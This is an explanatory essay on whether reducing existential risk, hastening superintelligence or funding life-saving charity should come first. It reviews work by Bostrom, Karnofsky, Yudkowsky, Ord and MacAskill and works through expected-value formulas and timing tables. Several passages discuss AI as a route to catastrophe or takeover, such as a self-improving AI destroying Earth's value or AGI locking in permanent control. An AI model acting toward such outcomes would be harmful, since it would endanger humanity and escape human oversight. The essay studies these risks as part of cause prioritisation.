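# Reducing existential risk, hastening the singularity, or saving lives now: when each should come first

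## What are the three options, and how can they be compared?

People who want to do as much good as they can with their money or their work disagree about where to start. Some try to lower the chance that a catastrophe destroys humanity. Others try to hasten the arrival of AI far more capable than any human, because they expect it to cure diseases, end poverty and perhaps halt ageing. Still others give to health programmes that prevent deaths this year. The three causes draw on much the same donors and graduates, and their supporters have argued for more than two decades over which should come first.

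Suppose an engineer, Ana, has $50,000 to give away and is thinking of changing jobs. She could donate the money to a charity that hands out mosquito nets where malaria kills small children. She could fund research on stopping engineered pandemics or keeping powerful AI under control, or do that research herself. She could also join an AI company and help it develop AI faster. To compare these options, she needs a few terms and a way to measure very different results on one scale.

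### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that kills everyone would count, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) also includes the case where humanity spreads through space but fails to do anything good with it. A war that kills a hundred million people belongs to the wider category of global catastrophic risks, and is existential only if the survivors never recover.

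Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The singularity is the period of very rapid change that many people expect once AI exceeds human ability and speeds up its own improvement. The modern use of the word goes back to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after (Vinge, 1993). Hastening here means acting so that superintelligence arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

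A life-saving charity runs proven health programmes that prevent deaths now. The standard example is providing mosquito nets. Researchers have estimated how much such a charity spends for each death it prevents.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, twice that of saving five people for certain.

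The comparison also depends on whose lives are counted. On the impersonal view, a good life adds value whether or not the person would have existed anyway. On the person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do matters. If an asteroid killed everyone tonight, the loss would be about eight billion lives on the person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view it would also include all the future generations who would otherwise have lived.

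### The accounting

With those terms, three lines are enough to compare Ana's options:

- Risk reduction is worth (change in the probability of catastrophe) × (value of what would be lost).
- Hastening is worth (time gained) × (value per unit of time), minus any risk it adds, where the added risk costs (increase in the probability of catastrophe) × (value of what would be lost).
- Charity is worth (deaths averted) × (value of a life).

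Every change in these lines is a marginal effect: what one more dollar or hour changes, given what everyone else is already doing.

In a comment on *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from the charity recommender GiveWell, the philosopher Nick Beckstead estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. About seven billion people were alive at the time, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, even for someone who counts only people already alive. Beckstead found it plausible, though he said he could not show it, that a lifetime of effective donations could cut the risk by one in a billion, which would save seven expected lives on the same count. If averting a death costs around $5,000, Ana could save as many people with $35,000 of mosquito nets. If she also counts future generations, the seven might become seven thousand or seven trillion, depending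 on how many people she expects and how much weight she gives each of them.

The value of hastening superintelligence also depends on how much a catastrophe would destroy, because hastening can change the risk of one. Suppose Ana's work brings superintelligence one day closer, and that this is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives (an invented figure). If eight billion lives are at stake, an added risk of one in eight million cancels the whole gain. If future generations are also at stake, a far smaller added risk would cancel it, which is the point Bostrom built on in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". But hastening can also reduce the risk. If superintelligence would protect people from some other disaster, getting it early would bring both its other benefits and that protection sooner, as the earliest advocates of speed believed.

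The value of each of the two more ambitious options is how much Ana can lower existential risk or hasten the singularity, multiplied by how much the future at stake is worth. If either factor is zero, the option is worth nothing. Perhaps nobody can change the risk or the date, because humanity is doomed or safe regardless, or because an AI company will release its next system on the same day whether or not Ana joins. The future may be worth little because it will be short or unhappy, or because future people deserve less weight. The estimates may also be so poor that Ana cannot tell whether she is helping.

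Bostrom illustrated that last problem with the question of whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. It promises medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. But somebody will build it anyway, and it is better that responsible people get there first, which favors funding it again. If they are already ahead, though, more money only shortens the time to prepare. On the other hand, nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, which leaves more time. However, superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the reverse, so perhaps it is best to hold nanotechnology back. Each step reverses the answer, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that the last step he had reached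 was the final one.

Ana can check much more about the nets. She can count how many the charity handed out, and researchers can measure how many children died with and without them. The nets' long-run effects are harder to check, because fewer deaths and more wealth change the world in ways nobody tracks. Bostrom found it very difficult to say whether faster economic growth is good or bad for humanity's survival.

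### Slowing down as a way of reducing risk

Ana could also try to delay superintelligence. This gives up some time in exchange for a lower probability of catastrophe, so it counts as risk reduction. Bostrom's best guess in 2014 was that AI should arrive somewhat later than it would by default. He also wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because faster chips bring AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare, and because enough computing power might let people build AI without understanding it. He called the argument far from conclusive. Someone who expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon might reasonably gamble on getting AI as soon as possible.

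The general policy, called differential technological development, is to hold back technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. It has odd implications. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The list is useful by ordinary standards, but its largest effect might be to speed up AI research slightly, in which case she may have made the world worse in expectation.

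### From speed to safety at the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught writer on AI, was the best-known early advocate of speed and later became one of the best-known advocates of caution. In 1997 he worked out an argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible, which he reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, then every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility drops out of any expected-value sum. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since humans have failed to find it, they should build something intelligent enough to find it for them. He later saw many errors in this argument, including the unstated assumption that whatever logic compels any mind to act must be the same thing that humans mean by "right".

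Yudkowsky (2000) also made a more practical argument. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed building a "seed AI", a program at first less intelligent than a human that would redesign itself until it surpassed us. He set a deadline of 2010 and preferred 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of human extinction, and he wanted an AI running before a war with nanotechnological weapons could kill everyone. He was arguing for speed as a way to reduce existential risk, but he left out the chance that the AI itself would be the catastrophe.

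The plan called for a nonprofit, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian and Sabine Atkins funded it, and its original purpose was to accelerate AI. Its work included safety from early on. When Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute could now take tax-deductible donations, he listed "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, as a subject of study alongside seed AI.

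In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his early proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had admitted that an AI could go wrong without believing that it might really happen. He had also used the standard argument for haste, that if careful people delay, careless people will win. In the same essay he answered that being the best available project is no protection if that project still kills everyone. According to Wikipedia, the Singularity Institute changed its own focus in 2005. In a later statement of purpose, it undertook to ensure that the effects of advanced machine intelligence are "beneficial for society". It afterwards became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

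Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubted that caution would work. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to finish first, and therefore unlikely to affect the future at all. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan ends well. Both points seem right, and together they put a careful group in a bad position if it cannot slow its rivals.

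### The charity evaluators respond

By 2010, GiveWell's readers were asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied in a GiveWell post. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but didn't think the institute was a strong place to donate.

In the comments, Paul Crowley argued for reducing existential risk by asking how, if you care about total welfare, even the best charity for people alive today could match one that achieves a small reduction in that risk. Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity working on existential risk ended life by mistake. Crowley answered that donors don't need confidence, only an expected change in the right direction that is large enough to matter.

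Karnofsky accepted Crowley's claim as literally stated, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential-risk charities. No project he had heard of convinced him that it would help humanity survive more than everyday good works do, since those also add to the money and talent humanity can draw on. He was also bothered that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people running the project.

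He also suspected a "Pascal's mugging", a case where someone promises a huge prize and you pay because you cannot prove that the chance of it is zero. Beckstead objected that small chances are often worth taking. People don't consider voting a Pascal's mugging, even though a swing-state voter has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Karnofsky replied that he objected to the lack of trustworthy figures, not to small chances. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. Beckstead answered that you can be sure a probability exceeds some low threshold without knowing its exact value.

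Two years later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. His main worry was that it might increase the danger. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built an all-powerful AI with goals it believed to be friendly, even if a hundred of the best experts had checked the proof, because nobody would have tested the theory on anything smaller first. He preferred "tool" AI, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, to "agent" AI, which acts on its own. He expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. That prediction has not held up well, since companies now sell agents widely, but his objection about testing doesn't depend on it.

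Karnofsky judged the cause separately from the charity. He called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared.

### The 2014 conversation

Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded a conversation about existential risk. They agreed on more than their followers might have guessed. Karnofsky complained that people kept citing "Astronomical Waste" to him as if it settled where to give, though it doesn't address whether a problem is neglected. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to something like the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Karnofsky said existential risk was underfunded and that he expected to put money into it.

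Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much anyone can know about the future. Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards that stayed flat for most of history and then rose steeply, and argued that nobody really understands why. He thought any unprecedented disaster might end the rise permanently, so he saw little use in separating existential risks from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky pointed out that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects matters ninety times as much as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could distinguish real threats that precisely. He thought people who simply did good things had a much better record than people who tried to picture where the world was heading. Yudkowsky replied with a story in which philanthropists fix malaria and then bad government, the whole planet grows rich, and one night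 an AI improves itself and turns the Earth into something of almost no value.

They disagreed about speed as well. Karnofsky argued that if more people work on protective technologies than on dangerous ones, faster progress leaves less time for someone malicious to get lucky. Yudkowsky thought that societies fund protection only after something has gone badly wrong, and that when technology moves faster, the first accident is bigger and the next one follows sooner. Muehlhauser added that economic growth probably speeds up ordinary AI research more than safety research, because many teams can do ordinary research at once, while safety research has to go step by step. Karnofsky also believed that advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of AI might explain the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible.

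That probably doesn't explain their whole disagreement, because Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also combined their guesses differently. When two views of the world seemed about equally plausible to Karnofsky, he gave them roughly equal weight instead of following the one with the bigger numbers. Yudkowsky tested this approach with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer one dollar and has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing a stranger a million. Each ticket does ten dollars of expected harm, yet people who consider only the likelier outcome will keep buying. Karnofsky answered that he would treat well-measured odds differently from a wild guess. Yudkowsky didn't consider AI a long shot in any case, since he put the probability at more than 50%.

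The last dispute was over how much the future is worth. Yudkowsky held that causing someone to exist is worth less than saving a life, but not ten times less, so a future with vast numbers of people outweighs nearly everything else. Karnofsky compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He very much wanted to remove the dirt, but he was much less sure that a bigger painting is better in proportion to its size. He could imagine a happy civilisation of any size being worth only three times as much as a happy one of seven billion people. Yudkowsky said that if he could see the intergalactic future, he would recognise at once how much it was worth, and that people who can predict they will change their minds should do so now. Karnofsky predicted that in ten years he would probably see what was wrong with the argument.

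## If all future lives count equally, does safety come before speed?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate the size of the future whose value Karnofsky and Yudkowsky later debated. He wrote mainly for utilitarians, who want total well-being to be as large as possible, and he counted a life in the distant future as much as a life today. He argued that his estimate supports putting safety before speed, though it seems at first to make speed matter most.

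### The cost of one second's delay

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom supposed that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) people, which makes 10²³ people alive at once. If each lives about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10²³ possible lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ possible lives.

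That is his cautious figure, and he also calculated one for people whose minds run on computers. A planet-sized computer that captured a star's energy might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. Unlike the cautious figure, this one depends on simulated brains having experiences like those of living ones.

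Ana's $50,000 of mosquito nets would save about ten people. If she could instead bring the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second, she would add ten trillion lives, even on the cautious figure. Almost any contribution to technological progress, however small, therefore seems to do vastly more good than the nets.

### Trading delay against risk

But a delay only postpones the settlement of space, while an existential catastrophe prevents it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could plausibly change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million. He concluded that a utilitarian's priorities "number one, two, three and four" should all be to reduce existential risk.

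This result depends on the length of the future. The number of lives lost per second, whether 10¹³ or 10²⁹, doesn't affect it, because that number multiplies the losses from delay and from catastrophe equally and so cancels out.

Suppose civilisation has a probability p of surviving the dangers just ahead and, if it survives, will last T years and produce the same value, v, in each. Its expected value is p × T × v. Reaching this future a year sooner adds one good year, provided the end date stays the same, and so raises the expected value by p × v. Raising the probability of catastrophe by r reduces the expected value by r × T × v. The gain and loss are equal when r = p/T. If survival is nearly certain and the future would last a billion years, a rise in risk of one in a billion cancels the gain from arriving a year sooner. If humanity has only an even chance of surviving, a rise of one in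 two billion is enough, because the extra year is less likely to happen.

Estimates of T vary widely. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, perhaps a billion if it lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and trillions if it lasts as long as stars keep forming. The table adds a future of one century for comparison and assumes that survival is nearly certain.

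| Length of the future | Rise in risk that cancels a one-year gain | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 100 | 1 year |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 1 trillion | 10 billion years |

We can also estimate the exchange rate from how fast the universe's resources are slipping away. Galaxies move beyond our reach every year as space expands, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a similar rate of about one part in 10 billion, on the grounds that the universe has already lasted about 10 billion years and is unlikely to decay much faster than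 that. At that rate, a decade's delay would lose about a billionth of everything humanity could achieve. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

Suppose Ana expects that by joining an AI company she would bring superintelligence forward by one hour. If the future lasts a billion years, an increase in existential risk of about one in nine trillion would cancel that gain. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and Ana can't assume hers is exactly zero. On the impersonal view, she should judge the job almost entirely by whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and treat the hour as a tie-breaker. This could still favour speed if getting superintelligence early would make humanity safer. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares only about people already alive would have to balance speed against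 safety.

### What the exchange rate takes for granted

The calculation assumes that value adds up across people, so that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Bostrom thought he could relax this assumption, as long as some significant part of what matters adds up in roughly that way. Karnofsky's doubts about size weaken the case for speed more than the case for safety. If value approaches a ceiling, and a long future would nearly reach it, an extra year at the end adds almost nothing, while extinction still loses nearly all the value. Such a ceiling does strengthen the case for mosquito nets, though, because the future is no longer trillions of times as valuable as the present.

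It also assumes that a benefit is worth the same whenever it comes. Bostrom said that his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it does not hold at an ordinary economic discount rate. If a benefit loses 1% of its value each year merely because it comes later, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay.

The case for putting safety first also depends on the future being long and good. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction in every century for ever, it could expect to last about 10,000 years, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth about a hundred years of delay. Bostrom reasoned that people generally think present lives are worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide lives at least as good. If he was wrong and future lives would on balance be miserable, both hastening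 that future and surviving to reach it would make things worse.

Finally, Bostrom assumed that a delay would bring the same future, only later. In practice, a delay might lead to a different future, because other people would be in charge or other technologies would have come first. That future might also end at a different time.

### If speed also brings the end forward

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research group Forethought, Ord argued that the value of moving every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, one year ahead of schedule depends on how humanity eventually ends. The usual view is that such an advance would make life better in every later year, since living standards tend to rise, but Ord replied that humanity will not last forever.

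Suppose progress runs a year ahead. If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, because the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which may be far higher. But if people cause their own end, by using up their resources or by inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year early. They live through the same history, minus one year. Ord compared this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

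Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives formulas for the value of advancing progress by d years. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, the advance is worth about (v₁ − v₀) × d, where v₀ is the value humanity produces in a year now and v₁ is the value it will produce in its final year. If the end also comes d years earlier, the advance is worth about −v₀ × d. For example, if a year is worth 1 today and will be worth 100 at the end, a one-year advance gains 99 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. Neither result grows with the length of the future.

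The value of lowering existential risk grows with the value of the future. If humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the entire future rises by 1.25%. Ord considered a future that lasts a million years, ends at a fixed time and stays at a high level of value for a long stretch. He calculated that advancing progress by one year would then be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thought the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

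Bostrom concluded that safety comes before speed even when the future has a fixed end, which is the case more favourable to speed. Stars burn out whatever people do, so starting sooner gains time. If hastening progress also brings the end forward, speed has no gain to offset the risk. For example, if superintelligence will kill everyone soon after it arrives, hastening it does harm even if it doesn't make disaster more likely, because everyone loses the time they would have had before it.

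Ord, who describes himself as an advocate for progress, did not conclude that progress is bad. Advancing by a year could let humanity skip some of the danger it would otherwise have faced during that year. People could also advance defensive technologies or moral understanding ahead of everything else. But these arguments are about risk and which kinds of progress to choose, so they don't support the simple claim that sooner is better.

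Advocates of speed could also argue that superintelligence would permanently increase the *rate* of progress, which is worth much more than a head start. If people did in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, the benefit would grow with the length of the future, at least if the end date is fixed and the last years are better than average. Ord's answer was that bringing forward a breakthrough that would have happened anyway counts only as a head start. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers brought it forward, but it would have been invented without them. The same is true of superintelligence if a rival company would build it a few months later.

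### From survival to the course of history

According to the EA Forum's entry on speeding up development, Beckstead divided attempts to improve the world into three kinds: speeding up development, "trajectory changes" and "proximate benefits". Proximate benefits are the ordinary, fairly predictable results of good works, such as curing a child's blindness. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how well civilisation develops. Examples include reducing existential risk and anything that would make life slightly better in every later century.

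Beckstead's 2014 essay, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, used this idea to adjust Bostrom's argument. Beckstead agreed that the future is so large that lasting effects outweigh brief ones. He argued that it follows that people should attend to the whole development of civilisation, including changes too small to count as saving or destroying it, not that they should choose actions by their effect on existential risk.

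He supported this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them, people will be slightly better off for two centuries and then much worse off for many centuries. Most people think the community should conserve, and if conservation would affect a hundred times as many people, it seems a hundred times as important. Beckstead called this the Principle of Scale. Applied to the whole future, it implies that a modest but permanent improvement in people's lives outweighs any short-term good.

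The argument has wider appeal than Bostrom's because it doesn't require anyone to believe that creating extra people is good, only to care that whoever does live should live well. Beckstead admitted to some hand-waving in the final step, where he assumed that people today can improve life for an overwhelming number of future people. Some philosophers also reject the Principle of Scale because they think helping one more person matters less when very many people already exist.

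### Maxipok and the futures in between

Bostrom's rule for people who want to do good impartially is Maxipok, or "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. If Beckstead is right, the rule might leave something out, because two OK futures can differ greatly in value.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed this objection for Forethought in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagined that terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also impose permanent authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future without this government is worth 100 units. Declining the government then gives a 99% chance of 100 units, an expected value of 99, while accepting it guarantees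 95. Accepting it gains one unit from added safety and loses five from the lower quality of the future, yet under Maxipok we should still accept it.

The objection gives risk reduction a rival in lasting improvements to the future, but it doesn't strengthen the case for speed. A lasting 1% improvement in a billion-year future would justify about 10 million years of delay, as would a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

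Maxipok would still be sound if futures fell into two groups, very good and nearly worthless, and nobody could bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply in this way. In a reply to Beckstead, he suggested that they might, because many civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best possible course. In *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of their case, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) answered with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they never change his mind. Great wealth wouldn't guarantee convergence either. People who already have everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on their ideals, but those ideals could include covering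 the galaxy with temples.

Dichotomy might also hold if value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi would not trade a world of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace with a restored Earth for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still. If that world is already close to the best possible, perhaps most surviving civilisations would do about as well. But an upper limit on value does not imply a lower one, and a world with ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Some surviving futures could then be far worse than extinction, and a rule that aims at survival alone would be dangerous.

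The last defence they considered is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than nearly any other. A civilisation that missed it would be almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it looked. They were undecided about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than others. On the other hand, the felt intensity of light and sound rises much more slowly than the physical intensity. Even if the claim is true, different groups might settle different parts of space, and those that use their resources best might control a tenth of the stars or two thirds of them. The total value could then fall anywhere between the extremes, and people today might shift the shares a little.

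A supporter of Maxipok could drop Dichotomy and argue instead that only extinction lasts, while dictatorships and reforms eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi think that some arrangements could become permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself and check each copy against the original. The first settlers to reach a star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. MacAskill and Assadi add that if only extinction lasts, the right rule is to keep civilisation going, and an AI civilisation that had replaced humanity might satisfy that rule, a result few supporters of Maxipok would be happy with.

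Instead, they recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include what legal rights to give digital minds, how to divide resources in space, and how to keep a single country or company from controlling AGI.

### The case for keeping the rule

Commenters on *Against Maxipok* on the EA Forum defended a more modest version of Maxipok. One pointed out that Bostrom had called it "a rule of thumb" at best. Every rule of thumb gives the wrong answer in some cases, so finding such a case does not refute Maxipok. Critics need to show that people would do better overall by following another rule, and this commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that.

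The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that predictably lead away from the best futures might eliminate more than 90% of the future's value. Those arrangements would then count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok. Another commenter considered a future in which a vast number of groups divide up space. Their successes and failures would average out, and people today could do little to change the average, so the priority would be surviving until the division. A third thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

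Ord's framework probably offers the best defence. In his formulas, a permanent proportional improvement and a reduction in existential risk both multiply the value of the whole future, so the one with the larger percentage effect is worth more. But the improvement must be something that would never have happened otherwise. If people would have adopted the same reform a century later, introducing it now gains only a century of benefit, out of perhaps a billion years. Preventing extinction meets this condition much more easily, since extinction can't be reversed.

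This defence is weaker if, after some point, nobody will be able to change the arrangements. A reform delayed by a century would then come too late, while an improvement made before that point could last as long as civilisation does. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how likely such a point is, and on whether people like Ana could recognise better arrangements in time. Ana may not have to settle the dispute before she chooses. Working to stop one company from gaining permanent control of AGI reduces existential risk if the company's rule would have been disastrous, and improves the surviving future if its rule would only have been worse than the alternatives.

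## If only people alive today count, is it better to hurry?

A billion-year future makes safety far more important than speed only if the lives in that future count. The person-affecting view counts only people who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do. Hardly any future people will exist whatever we do because, as Bostrom noted at the end of "Astronomical Waste", almost any large choice affects which sperm fertilises which egg, so different policies produce different people. In practice, the view therefore counts only people alive now.

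Bostrom first supposed that nobody alive today will live to see humanity settle space. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, the world's population when he wrote. He considered this a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Current figures support him. About 62 million people die each year. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 80 million expected lives, so it does about as much good as preventing every death in the world for fifteen months. That is a large benefit, but it no longer outweighs everything else. Bostrom concluded that there was "no easy answer", and that people should work wherever they are best placed to contribute.

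Bostrom then supposed that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, because a singularity or a cure for ageing could come within their lifetimes. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasts. How much these people would gain was less clear. Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people of modest means, so extra wealth may add little. But advanced technology might let people use wealth to live longer and increase their mental powers, and Bostrom saw no obvious point at which further gains of that kind would stop being valuable. Even a small chance of living for billions of subjective years could then be worth more than everything else a person can expect.

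Extinction would destroy that chance, as would dying of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh safety against speed. Bostrom did not work out how to do this in his 2003 paper.

### The deaths that delay would cost

People who want AI to advance as fast as possible, often called accelerationists, argue that delay causes deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called it a form of murder to prevent AI that would have saved people.

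In a 2026 online discussion of Bostrom's work, a supporter of acceleration argued at more length that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including the readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. The supporter also refused to take seriously any moral theory that treats everyone alive as negligible beside 10²³ possible people, but admitted that the case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low. Another reader objected that failing to develop a cure is not the same as harming someone, since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before a discovery. The supporter answered that a government that forbids research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. This dispute doesn't affect an expected-value comparison, which counts a death the same whoever is to blame.

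If only people alive today count, speed becomes a serious consideration, but whether to hurry still depends on how much risk it adds. Suppose that superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths on the day it arrived. This is a generous assumption, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. Getting superintelligence a year sooner would then save 62 million people, or about 0.8% of those alive. Raising the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points would cancel that gain. If Ana's job at an AI company would bring superintelligence forward by an hour, an added extinction risk of about one in a million would cancel her contribution, compared with one in nine trillion on the impersonal view.

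### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out the trade-off he had left open, considering only people alive now and leaving future generations for later work. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. He rejected the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

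In his first model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

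(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below about 97%.

Bostrom also gave a version that takes quality of life into account. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise from 97% to nearly 99%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33% at equal quality of life, or 67% if life became twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing.

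### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the most plausible option, which is to launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's second model finds the best date. People die at the rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀. Research reduces this probability by a fraction g each year, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Average life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

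t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all.

Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% a year, so that r is about 0.105. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about 9.4 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 19%. In the model, a fifth of the people now alive die during the wait. Even so, someone alive today has a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch happens at once. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 5%, it is best not to wait.

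At this pace of research, it is best to launch once the risk falls to 19%, whatever it was at the start. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have lived through the launch, so the gain and the loss are equal. Below 19%, waiting would lose more lives than it saves.

The table applies Bostrom's formula to other cases.

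| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | none | none | 8.8 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 20% | none | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

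The longest waits come when the risk is high and research makes moderate progress. Very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and if research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. At a 1% yearly improvement, the formula implies that launching immediately is best even with a 50% chance that it kills everyone.

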